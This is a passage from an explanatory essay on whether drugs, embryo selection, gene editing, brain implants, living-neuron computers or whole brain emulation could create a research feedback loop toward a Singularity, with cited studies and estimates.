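Drugs would be the fastest biological method, since they act on adults within hours. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials that compared single doses with a placebo. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. These gains would equal about 3 and 2 IQ points, though the trials measured abilities such as memory and attention rather than IQ.

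The same three drugs gave worse results on harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 volunteers to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations but found poorer solutions on average. Those who did well on the placebo tended to do badly on methylphenidate, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve the best researchers.

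Supplements have done no better. *SRG 4* mentions that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, would not have been surprised if creatine gave ordinary people 3 IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) tested creatine on 123 people and found no statistically significant gain on either of their main tests, though they couldn't rule out a small one.

Drugs also lack a strong feedback loop. A drug that made pharmacologists slightly sharper might help them find a better one, but methylphenidate has been on the market for about seventy years and no drug has clearly surpassed it.

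### How parents can select an embryo

Genetic methods offer larger gains, and fertility companies already sell the simplest one. It works like this:

1. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and note which common variants tend to go with higher test scores. Thousands do, each by a tiny amount.
2. They give every variant a weight. Adding up the weights of the variants in someone's DNA gives that person's *polygenic score*.
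3. A fertility clinic collects a woman's eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for several days.
4. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA and calculates the scores.
5. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. If it doesn't lead to a birth, they try the next.

The expected benefit is a simple product:

average gain = spread of the predictions × how far the best embryo stands above the average

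The second factor depends only on the number of embryos. The best of ten is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed that predictions for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls this assumption conservative and reports that Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) found much smaller gains. The last column shows what the company Nucleus Genomics claimed in 2026.

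| Number of embryos | Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | Nucleus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | – | – |
| 5 | – | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | – | – |

The estimates differ because they assume different spreads in embryos' genetic scores for IQ. Siblings differ in IQ with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. Shulman and Bostrom, who asked what mature genetics might achieve, used a spread of 7.5 points, which requires a score that accounts for half of the variance between siblings (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Karavani and colleagues used the scores available in 2019, and their estimated gains imply a spread of about 2 points, or 4 per cent of the variance.

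In a check of 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven, and height is easier to predict than intelligence.

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. In the 2014 figures, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds 7.3 points, and going on to a thousand adds only another 5.5.

### What companies claim in 2026

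Prediction has improved much since 2014, when the studies listed in *SRG 4* accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus says its newest score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings. That implies a spread of 4.6 points, and multiplying by 1.54 gives the 7 points in the table. Nucleus advertises 14 points, which is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. But parents who didn't use the service would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one.

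If some genetic variants happen to be common in a region with good schools, a score built from the general population will treat them as if they raised intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers must compare siblings to find out how much predictive power remains once such effects are removed. Nucleus did so with about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. But all of them had European ancestry, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that such scores work less well for people of other ancestries. The "IQ" is also the result of a two-minute test with 13 questions, and the 19 per cent was adjusted upward to account for the test's unreliability.

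*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, estimates a similar gain of 6 points from ten embryos but treats the gain as unimpressive, because a person's score changes by 8 points on average when they retake a test a month later. That's a fair comparison for a couple paying for the service, but it matters less for the loop, since random errors cancel out over thousands of children and a real average gain remains.

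Even if Nucleus is right, its predictions for individuals are weak. With a score that accounts for 19 per cent of the variance, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent sibling about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

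Ten usable embryos is also optimistic. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) says many couples get only two or three from a round of treatment. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models the losses when embryos are abnormal, don't survive freezing or fail to implant. Before those losses, the expected gain from ten embryos was about 3 points with the best score of 2016. In two groups of real patients, it was only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Losses on that scale would reduce Nucleus's 7 points to between 1 and 1.6. Younger, more fertile couples would do better.

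Only 2.8 per cent of American babies are born through IVF (fertilisation outside the body), according to Exame. If every one of them gained 5 IQ points, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 5 per cent. That would be welcome if you want more scientists, but it wouldn't set off a Singularity.

### Ten generations in a dish

The gains would be much larger if clinics could make eggs from ordinary cells, such as skin cells. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. With 500 embryos and the accuracy that Nucleus claims, the average gain would be about 14 points, nearly the 15-point shift in the first table.

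Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would also allow *iterated embryo selection*, which, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described in its current form in 2009. The laboratory would:

1. make a number of embryos and select those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
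4. repeat until the changes add up, and only then let a woman carry an embryo to term.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos in each generation would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five generations and up to 130 after ten. They expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, but thought laboratory-made eggs and sperm could change this.

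In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-screening company, argued that someone with the favourable version of every relevant genetic variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average. A simple model shows how such a number can arise. If you toss 10,000 coins, the number of heads will average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Nobody has ever come close to that by chance, but someone could reach it by turning over the tails one by one.

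Hsu conceded that IQ scores may mean nothing so far beyond the natural range. As evidence that selection can go that far, he pointed to farm animals such as broiler chickens, which have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. But broilers still suffer from weak legs and hearts, even though breeders could watch each generation grow up and stop breeding from sick birds. In iterated selection, nobody would see how the intermediate generations turned out. A biologist's reply to Hsu, *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), ridicules the idea of turning every gene up to its maximum. The coin model does assume that the effects of variants keep adding up however many are changed, which data from ordinary people can't test.

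The technique also needs lab-made human eggs, which nobody can yet produce. In 2016 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, as normal eggs do. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs grew for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. Because each attempt uses up a donated egg, the method couldn't supply the hundreds of eggs that large-scale selection needs.

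Branwen also warns that strong selection can accidentally discard useful variants, and that the first optimised embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. These embryos would be barely related to the people raising them unless the laboratory crossed them with the parents' own cells, which would undo most of the gain. He adds that stem-cell research has no price curve from which to forecast a date, and that human cloning, which people once expected soon, has apparently never happened.

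### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only choose among variants the parents already have, while editing could add others. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) present calculations in *Heritable polygenic editing* suggesting that changing a fairly small number of variants in an embryo could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and other illnesses. They expect such editing to become feasible within three decades. Shai Carmi, the senior researcher on Karavani's study, replied in *Nature* with Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell that embryo editing remains unsafe and that the predicted benefits are unproven.

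One of the main difficulties with gene editing is finding the variants that cause differences in a trait. A polygenic score often relies on a marker that sits near the causal variant. Parents who select an embryo with the marker usually get the causal variant too, but editing only the marker does not change the trait. Many variants also affect several traits, so a change that lowers one risk may raise another.

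Intelligence is harder to improve by gene editing than the diseases that Visscher and colleagues considered, because few variants have large effects on it. An older estimate in *Embryo editing* is that 15 edits would add about 6 IQ points, or 0.4 points each. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take nearly 40 correct edits, and probably more, since an editor would use the most valuable variants first.

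Researchers have so far edited one or two genes at a time in human embryos. The New York Times (2026) reported in June that researchers had used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, to alter genes that affect cholesterol and haemoglobin, sometimes both in the same embryo. They saw none of the extensive damage that the older CRISPR method can cause, but some embryos had the change in only some of their cells, a problem called mosaicism. Nobody tried to grow these embryos into babies. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited one gene in embryos that became twin girls, and he went to prison for it.

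Scientists have made many more genetic changes in other settings. The Wyss Institute's *Editing genomes not dozens but thousands of times in one go* describes thousands of edits made in George Church's laboratory at Harvard. These edits were all in a repeated sequence, so a single guide molecule could find every site, whereas raising intelligence would require a different guide for almost every site. eGenesis, a company that Church co-founded, has produced living pigs with 69 edits, many of them also in repeated sequences. It edits pig cells in a dish, then selects and clones the successfully edited ones, a method that would require human cloning if used in people.

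*Methods for strong human germline engineering*, by the researcher and advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, surveys methods he considers plausibly feasible within two decades for making healthy people with heavily modified genomes. He pays particular attention to what he calls epigenomic correctness, which means having the right chemical marks on DNA to control which genes are active. Cells that have spent a long time in a dish may have the wrong marks even if every letter of their DNA is right, so progress in reading and editing DNA won't be enough by itself. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by another advocate, claims that the field is so neglected that an amateur can do groundbreaking work in it. Neglect could mean that easy discoveries remain, but scientists may also stay away because the experiments are hard to do safely and often illegal.

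Beyond the physical risks, ethicists object that the children can't consent and that a mistake in a heritable edit could pass to their descendants. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses the screening company Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If only the rich could pay, their children would have one more advantage. Countries such as the United Kingdom already forbid selection for intelligence. These concerns affect how many children would be born this way, though most don't affect whether the biology would work. The number of children matters because the multiplication in the first table depends on changing a whole population.

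### Four rounds in a century

If an embryo takes 25 years to become a working researcher, the first embryos enhanced in 2027 would start contributing in 2052, and a century would allow four enhanced generations. If each generation gains 7 IQ points and enhanced people have children only with one another, their descendants would average 128 by 2127. About 13 per cent of them would score above 145, some 95 times today's share. This change would be large, but everyone else would have a century to adapt to it.

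Iterated selection speeds up breeding but doesn't shorten the wait for each new round of smarter researchers. Ten generations of six months each take five years, and the resulting child still needs 25 years to become a researcher, so a round takes 30 years and only three fit in a century. A single round could raise intelligence enormously, but if the technique started to work in 2046, at the end of Benson-Tilsen's two decades, the first researchers it produced would begin their careers in about 2076.

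Highly intelligent children might begin useful research sooner. If they began at 15, a century would allow between six and seven rounds of ordinary selection. But childhood can't keep getting shorter, and by Ord's first condition a loop is never singular if its rounds stop shrinking. A software loop with three-month rounds would complete 100 rounds before the first enhanced embryo reached 25.

Enhancement methods can improve in the meantime. Polygenic scores got better after 2014 because unenhanced researchers collected more data. Such progress could continue for decades, and AI might speed it up, but the feedback would then come from AI rather than from enhanced people. The biological loop would matter most if AI stalled or if governments held it back for a generation. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion hoped that enhanced people could help deal with dangers such as those from AI, "assuming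 we last long enough for them to mature".

### Changing adult brains

Only methods that work on adults avoid the wait for children to grow up. Better nutrition mostly helps children, and the drugs tested so far do little. Gene editing in adults could in theory do more, and might improve a researcher's work within a year.

Doctors have begun to edit genes inside living patients. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a base editor made for his rare mutation. The editor had to correct only that one mutation, in the liver, which easily takes up the particles that carry the editor. The brain is much harder to reach. In the same year researchers corrected disease-causing mutations in the brains of mice, but they injected the mice soon after birth. Raising an adult's intelligence would mean making dozens or hundreds of different changes in a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons.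 The immune system may also attack the viruses that usually carry editors into the brain, which makes repeated doses risky.

Even if gene editors could be delivered perfectly to an adult's brain, they might raise intelligence very little, because many of the genes linked to intelligence are most active while the brain is forming, before birth and in early childhood. Some variants probably also affect how adult neurons communicate, but nobody knows how much editing only those would raise intelligence. An experiment in adult animals could start to answer this within a few years, much sooner than any study that has to wait for children to grow up.

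## Could brain implants or computers made of living neurons do it?

An electronic implant works in an adult brain without changing its genes, and some people can control a computer skillfully within a week of getting one. Engineers also grow neurons on chips, outside the body. Devices of both kinds already exist, so there is more evidence about them than about iterated embryo selection.

### From firing neurons to text

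When a neuron fires, its voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode close enough can detect the pulse. A brain-computer interface turns these pulses into typing roughly like this:

1. A surgeon or a surgical robot puts electrodes into the part of the cortex that controls movement. In many paralysed people this area still works, but its signals no longer reach the muscles.
2. The user attempts a series of known movements, such as bending one finger, and software learns which pattern of firing goes with each.
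3. The user then attempts any of these movements at will. The software estimates which one best matches the new pattern and types the corresponding letter.
4. A language model corrects unlikely spellings, much as a phone does.

To control a cursor or a robotic arm, the software estimates direction and speed instead of letters. Electrodes can also send signals into the brain by stimulating neurons with small currents. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which artificial sensations of touch helped a user control a robotic arm.

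### What the advocates hope for

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than creating pure AI. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He thought a direct link to the brain was feasible at low data rates, and that even 100 bits a second would greatly help people after a stroke. For much higher rates, he suggested tapping the optic nerve, or putting a grid of electrodes into an animal embryo so that its brain would develop around them.

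In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud. The computers would then do part of a person's thinking, but nobody has built such robots.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, wants people to keep pace with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him complaining, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." His plan depends on a faster channel between brain and computer, but much of what Vinge had in mind needs only a screen and good software.

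### About as fast as a mouse

The research group BrainGate published one of the best typing results in March 2026. Users of its brain implant attempt 30 different finger movements, each standing for a key, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the system needed as few as 30 practice sentences. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong.

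Systems that decode attempted speech can be faster. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reached 62 and 78 words a minute, but about a quarter of the words were wrong. A year later a system from UC Davis made far fewer mistakes but was slower. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's figure, which comes from the company itself.

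| What the user attempts | Team | Words a minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% |
| Speech | UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| Speech | UC Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Finger movements | BrainGate, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% |
| Finger movements | Neuralink, 2026 | up to 40 | not given |

For comparison, an expert typist manages about 120 words a minute, and a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation is 160. Neuralink is aiming for 140.

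Cursor control has come closer to what healthy people can do. Engineers measure it in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Someone who picks the right square out of 1,024 every second achieves 10 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of Neuralink's announcements, puts healthy people with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink users have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week.

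Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced that the American drug regulator had allowed it to start its first "pivotal" trial, the kind a company uses to seek approval for sale, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. Instead, Neuralink added about one participant a month between January and November.

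Communicating at 22 words a minute can transform life for someone who can't move or speak, but it is slower than a healthy person can type. Everyone in these trials has a serious disability, so the results can't show that an implant would make a healthy researcher better at research.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at Caltech, argue that a faster channel would make little difference to a healthy person, because the brain has so little to send. They begin with a typist:

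1. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second.
2. English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. On average, each character adds only about one bit of information.
3. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. As Meister explained to The Transmitter, this is like choosing one of about 1,000 possible strings of letters every second.

Other activities give similar figures. The best players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10 bits a second, and a champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

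Slow fingers don't seem to explain this. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study a scrambled cube and then solve it blindfolded. A recent record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube and 7.3 to solve it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so studying it meant taking in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or just under 12 bits a second. If hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been much quicker than solving it.

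Zheng and Meister think the limit exists because people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one after another. Any of about a thousand thoughts could come next, so it feels as though the mind could express them all at once with a better outlet. Zheng and Meister call this impression "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

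The exact number is doubtful. Their own list includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, and both 13 and 39 for spoken language, depending on the adjustment for how predictable speech is. But even a fourfold error would do little to support Musk's prediction. In 2024, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, he said that implants would beat existing records by orders of magnitude within years.

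### Could an implant get past the limit?

Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. That's a good reason not to treat 10 bits per second as the rate for everything the brain does. It offers less hope of faster research, unless the brain also does unconscious scientific work that an implant could read out.

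Jiang leaves this possibility open. Every measurement so far used a natural body and a fixed task, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. But an implant that reads such activity would also pick up words that the user considered and rejected. Someone would have to confirm which words to send, which takes time. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, especially for people whose nerves or muscles don't work, followed by strongly diminishing returns.

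Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has an interest in the answer, defends high data rates on other grounds in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A traffic camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Likewise, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to detect one simple choice. Paradromics says its device has collected more than 200 bits a second, but this measures what the device can pick up, not how fast a person could communicate through it.

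Angle also argues that people care about more than completing tasks. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The decision takes one bit, but a player who could only think "left" would miss the fun. This is a strong argument for giving paralysed people rich control of their bodies, but it doesn't suggest that healthy people would think faster with implants.

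Bostrom objects that healthy people can already get most of the benefits of an implant through their eyes and hands. His objection holds even if Zheng and Meister are wrong about the limit. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. If an implant delivered a scientific paper straight to the brain, the reader would still have to understand it.

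Faster output would also save little time. At 40 words a minute, a 6,000-word paper takes two and a half hours to type. If the research behind it took 500 hours, instant typing would save about half of one per cent of the total time.

Kurzweil's proposal partly escapes this objection, because his cloud computers would do some of the thinking as well as carry messages. But the extra intelligence would then come from software and chips, which would keep improving while the biological part stayed much the same. Something similar has happened in chess. Vinge suggested in 1993 that teams of people and computers should enter tournaments, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

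### Implants that help to design implants

A feedback loop would require people with implants to be better at developing the next implant. Suppose the first round of development takes five years and each new implant makes its designers 10 per cent faster. The second round would take about four and a half years and the third just over four. In theory, infinitely many rounds would fit into 55 years.

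In practice, the rounds would stop shrinking long before that. New software can reach existing users quickly, but new electrodes require new operations, and doctors must then watch for harm that may take years to appear. In Neuralink's first patient, many of the electrode threads slipped out of place after surgery. Neuralink took almost three years to get from that operation to permission for a pivotal trial. Engineers who thought faster would still have to wait to see whether scar tissue formed. Vinge's idea of letting a child's brain grow around the electrodes would be slower still, since the child would have to grow up first.

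Even the 10 per cent is generous, because there is no evidence yet of any gain for healthy people. The software that interprets brain signals has improved a lot, but mainly because of AI, which also improves without any implants.

Each thread that Neuralink pushes into the cortex displaces some tissue. The company is also considering an interface made of living neurons, for which it received a patent in November 2026, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain. The neurons would then grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. A patent doesn't show that this works in people, but neurons in a dish already exchange signals with computers.

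### The neurons that played Pong

Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published the best-known experiment in 2022, under the title *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. Their system, DishBrain, connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It worked like this:

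1. The neurons grew on an array of electrodes. Software stimulated one area of the culture, using the choice of electrode to represent the height of the ball and the rate of pulses to represent its distance.
2. The software compared the activity in other areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a short, regular burst of stimulation.
4. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation, and the game started again.

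The team chose this feedback because of a theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should come to favour activity that leads to hits. Rallies got longer within about five minutes, whereas cultures that received no feedback didn't improve. This is evidence that the feedback mattered, though it doesn't prove that the theory explains why.

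The cultures improved modestly and still often missed. They also seemed to start learning afresh in each session. An AI system from DeepMind had already learned to play Pong better than an expert human in 2013. Cortical Labs' researchers replied, in effect, that such systems need far more practice. In their comparison, which was limited to about 20 minutes' worth of play, the cultures improved more than three standard AI methods did. Learning from little practice would be valuable, but an advantage on one very simple game may not carry over to harder problems.

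The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the argument. Thirty scientists objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the experiment didn't justify the word. Kagan's team had defined it narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but many readers would take it to mean that the neurons could feel something. The experiment didn't test whether they could, and its result doesn't depend on it.

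### From flat cultures to organoids

*Organoid intelligence (OI)*, a 2023 paper by Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues, set out a research programme for computing with brain organoids. These are small balls of neurons and supporting cells grown from stem cells. A ball can hold many more connections than a flat layer of cells. But organoids have no blood supply, so cells in the middle starve if the ball gets too big. Hartung said an organoid contained about 50,000 cells and would need about 10 million to be useful for computing. The programme includes artificial channels to feed the cells, electrodes that wrap around the ball, and ethical research on whether organoids could suffer.

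Some experiments train only the software, not the neurons. In this approach, called *reservoir computing*, software sends signals into a culture of neurons and learns to interpret the complicated activity that results. In 2023, a team at Indiana University used an organoid in this way to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, with about 78 per cent accuracy.

### Neuron computers on sale

Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer made of living neurons, in 2025. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that it has 59 electrodes and keeps its cells alive for up to six months. By October 2026 there were 120 units in Melbourne and 20 in Singapore, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). Cortical Labs told Yeni Akit (*Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*)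 that about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay to use one remotely, and another 4,000 are waiting for access.

One customer, a laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, has trained a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart. Yeni Akit reports that training the neurons themselves could take several days, while reservoir computing took minutes. In later, unpublished work, the system could apparently still play the game after learning other tasks. That would be an advance on DishBrain, but most of the learning in reservoir computing takes place in ordinary software. To show how much the neurons contribute, researchers would have to replace them with a simple electronic circuit and see how much worse the system played.

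Cortical Labs has also linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem. Edwards (2026) writes in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that early experiments suggest HIVE could beat conventional AI at certain tasks. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

### Would neurons save energy?

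Cortical Labs says its neurons need very little energy. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts. At that rate, the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 would use about 50 millionths of a watt. But a rack of 30 CL1 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. Nearly all of this power must go to the electronics and the equipment that keeps the cells alive.

Nexithon Technologies notes that the CL1's maker has published no benchmark to support its energy claim, so any comparison with chips is rough. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was probably enough to match a human brain. If a brain does perform that many, and neurons in a dish compute as well as neurons in a brain, a CL1 would perform about 2 billion operations a second on 30 watts. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15, and the Colossus cluster needed about 1,500 watts for each of its chips. The H100 would therefore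 do more than 8,000 times as much computation per joule.

These assumptions could be unfair to the CL1. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* notes that some reports put its neuron count at 800,000. If that is right, and the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the chip is still about 20 times as efficient as the CL1. In larger cultures, more neurons could share the same life support, which is one reason to pursue organoids. At present, it would take 430,000 units, costing about $15 billion, to hold as many neurons as one brain, and the neurons wouldn't be connected as they are in a brain.

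Living computers are also hard to maintain and reproduce. RTVI reports that technicians in Singapore feed the cells every three days and supply them with a mixture of carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen. Cultures grown from the same stem cells wire themselves differently, so software must be retrained to interpret each one's signals. When a culture dies, its training is lost, because nobody can copy a trained culture the way companies copy trained AI systems.

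This makes a feedback loop very hard to start. A better neuron computer would have to help researchers grow the next one, and no culture has yet done anything like research. Each new culture would also need weeks or months to mature, and then training, all within a working life of about six months.

The Singapore team expects the cultures to be used mainly for testing drugs and studying brain diseases. That work could lead to better treatments, but those wouldn't make the next culture any better at computing. The cultures could contribute more to a Singularity if researchers used them to find out how neurons learn from so little practice. AI developers could then build that method into their software, which they can already copy.

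## Could brains be copied into computers?

Nobody can copy a trained culture of living neurons. Whole brain emulation would avoid this problem by turning a brain into a computer file. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, sets out a plan for doing this, and researchers still use it as their starting point.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to behave like the original, while an emulation has to do so for the same internal reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event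 or know that it didn't.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

The plan has three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so most of the workshop's participants wanted images with details of 5 nanometres. This step destroys the brain.
2. **Interpret.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The software must also estimate how strong each synapse is and how each kind of neuron responds to signals.
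3. **Simulate.** A computer updates the whole model a thousand or more times a second. It also runs a simple body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and something to do.

Copying a brain into a computer is attractive because nobody would need to understand how intelligence works, just as a clerk can copy a book in a language he can't read if he gets every letter right. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that some understanding is still necessary, because the people doing the copying must at least know which features of the brain matter and which they can ignore.

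### How much detail to copy

Someone who emulates an old games console on a modern computer copies the contents of the console's memory and the rules for changing them, but ignores the individual electrons. This works because the electrons affect the game only through the memory. Emulating a brain also requires a level of description below which the details don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

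*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists eleven possible levels of detail for simulating a brain and estimates the computing resources a human brain would need at each. The last column of the table below assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 10^15 operations a second.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | Chips needed for human speed |
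|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10 million | 100 billion |
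| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^28 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the answer lay between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so the poll leaves the requirement very uncertain. Even level 4 needs a thousand times the computing power that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, partly because he estimated what it would take to do the brain's work rather than to copy its parts.

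At level 4, memory is a bigger problem than speed. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about 28,000 of them, though far fewer could do the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues also regard memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for brains the size of a mammal's.

The roadmap forecast that $1 million would buy enough processing for level 4 between 2019 and 2042, depending on which price trend continued. In 2022 a thousand H100s cost about $34 million. If computation per dollar keeps improving 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, the same processing power will cost $1 million between about 2031 and 2036, which is within the forecast range. A rich company could already afford the computers for this level, but it has no digital copy of a brain to run on them.

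### A thousand copies of one researcher

Suppose a company emulates an excellent chip engineer, makes 1,000 copies and runs them at ten times human speed. In a year, the copies would do 10,000 years of work. Advocates expect emulation to speed up progress so much because no university could train engineers at that rate.

The calculation ignores several things. The copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so they would often have the same idea. If duplicated effort lowers the exponent λ to 0.5, the thousand copies progress only about 32 times as fast as one. Their extra speed raises this to about 316 times, which is still a lot, but only 3 per cent of the original figure. A test run at a chip factory takes as long as before, and a three-month wait would feel like two and a half years to the emulated engineers. They would also live through ten years for each calendar year,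 and might get bored, fall out with one another or refuse to work.

Running brain copies at level 4 would also require 10^22 operations a second, about seven times what the Colossus 2 data centre can perform.

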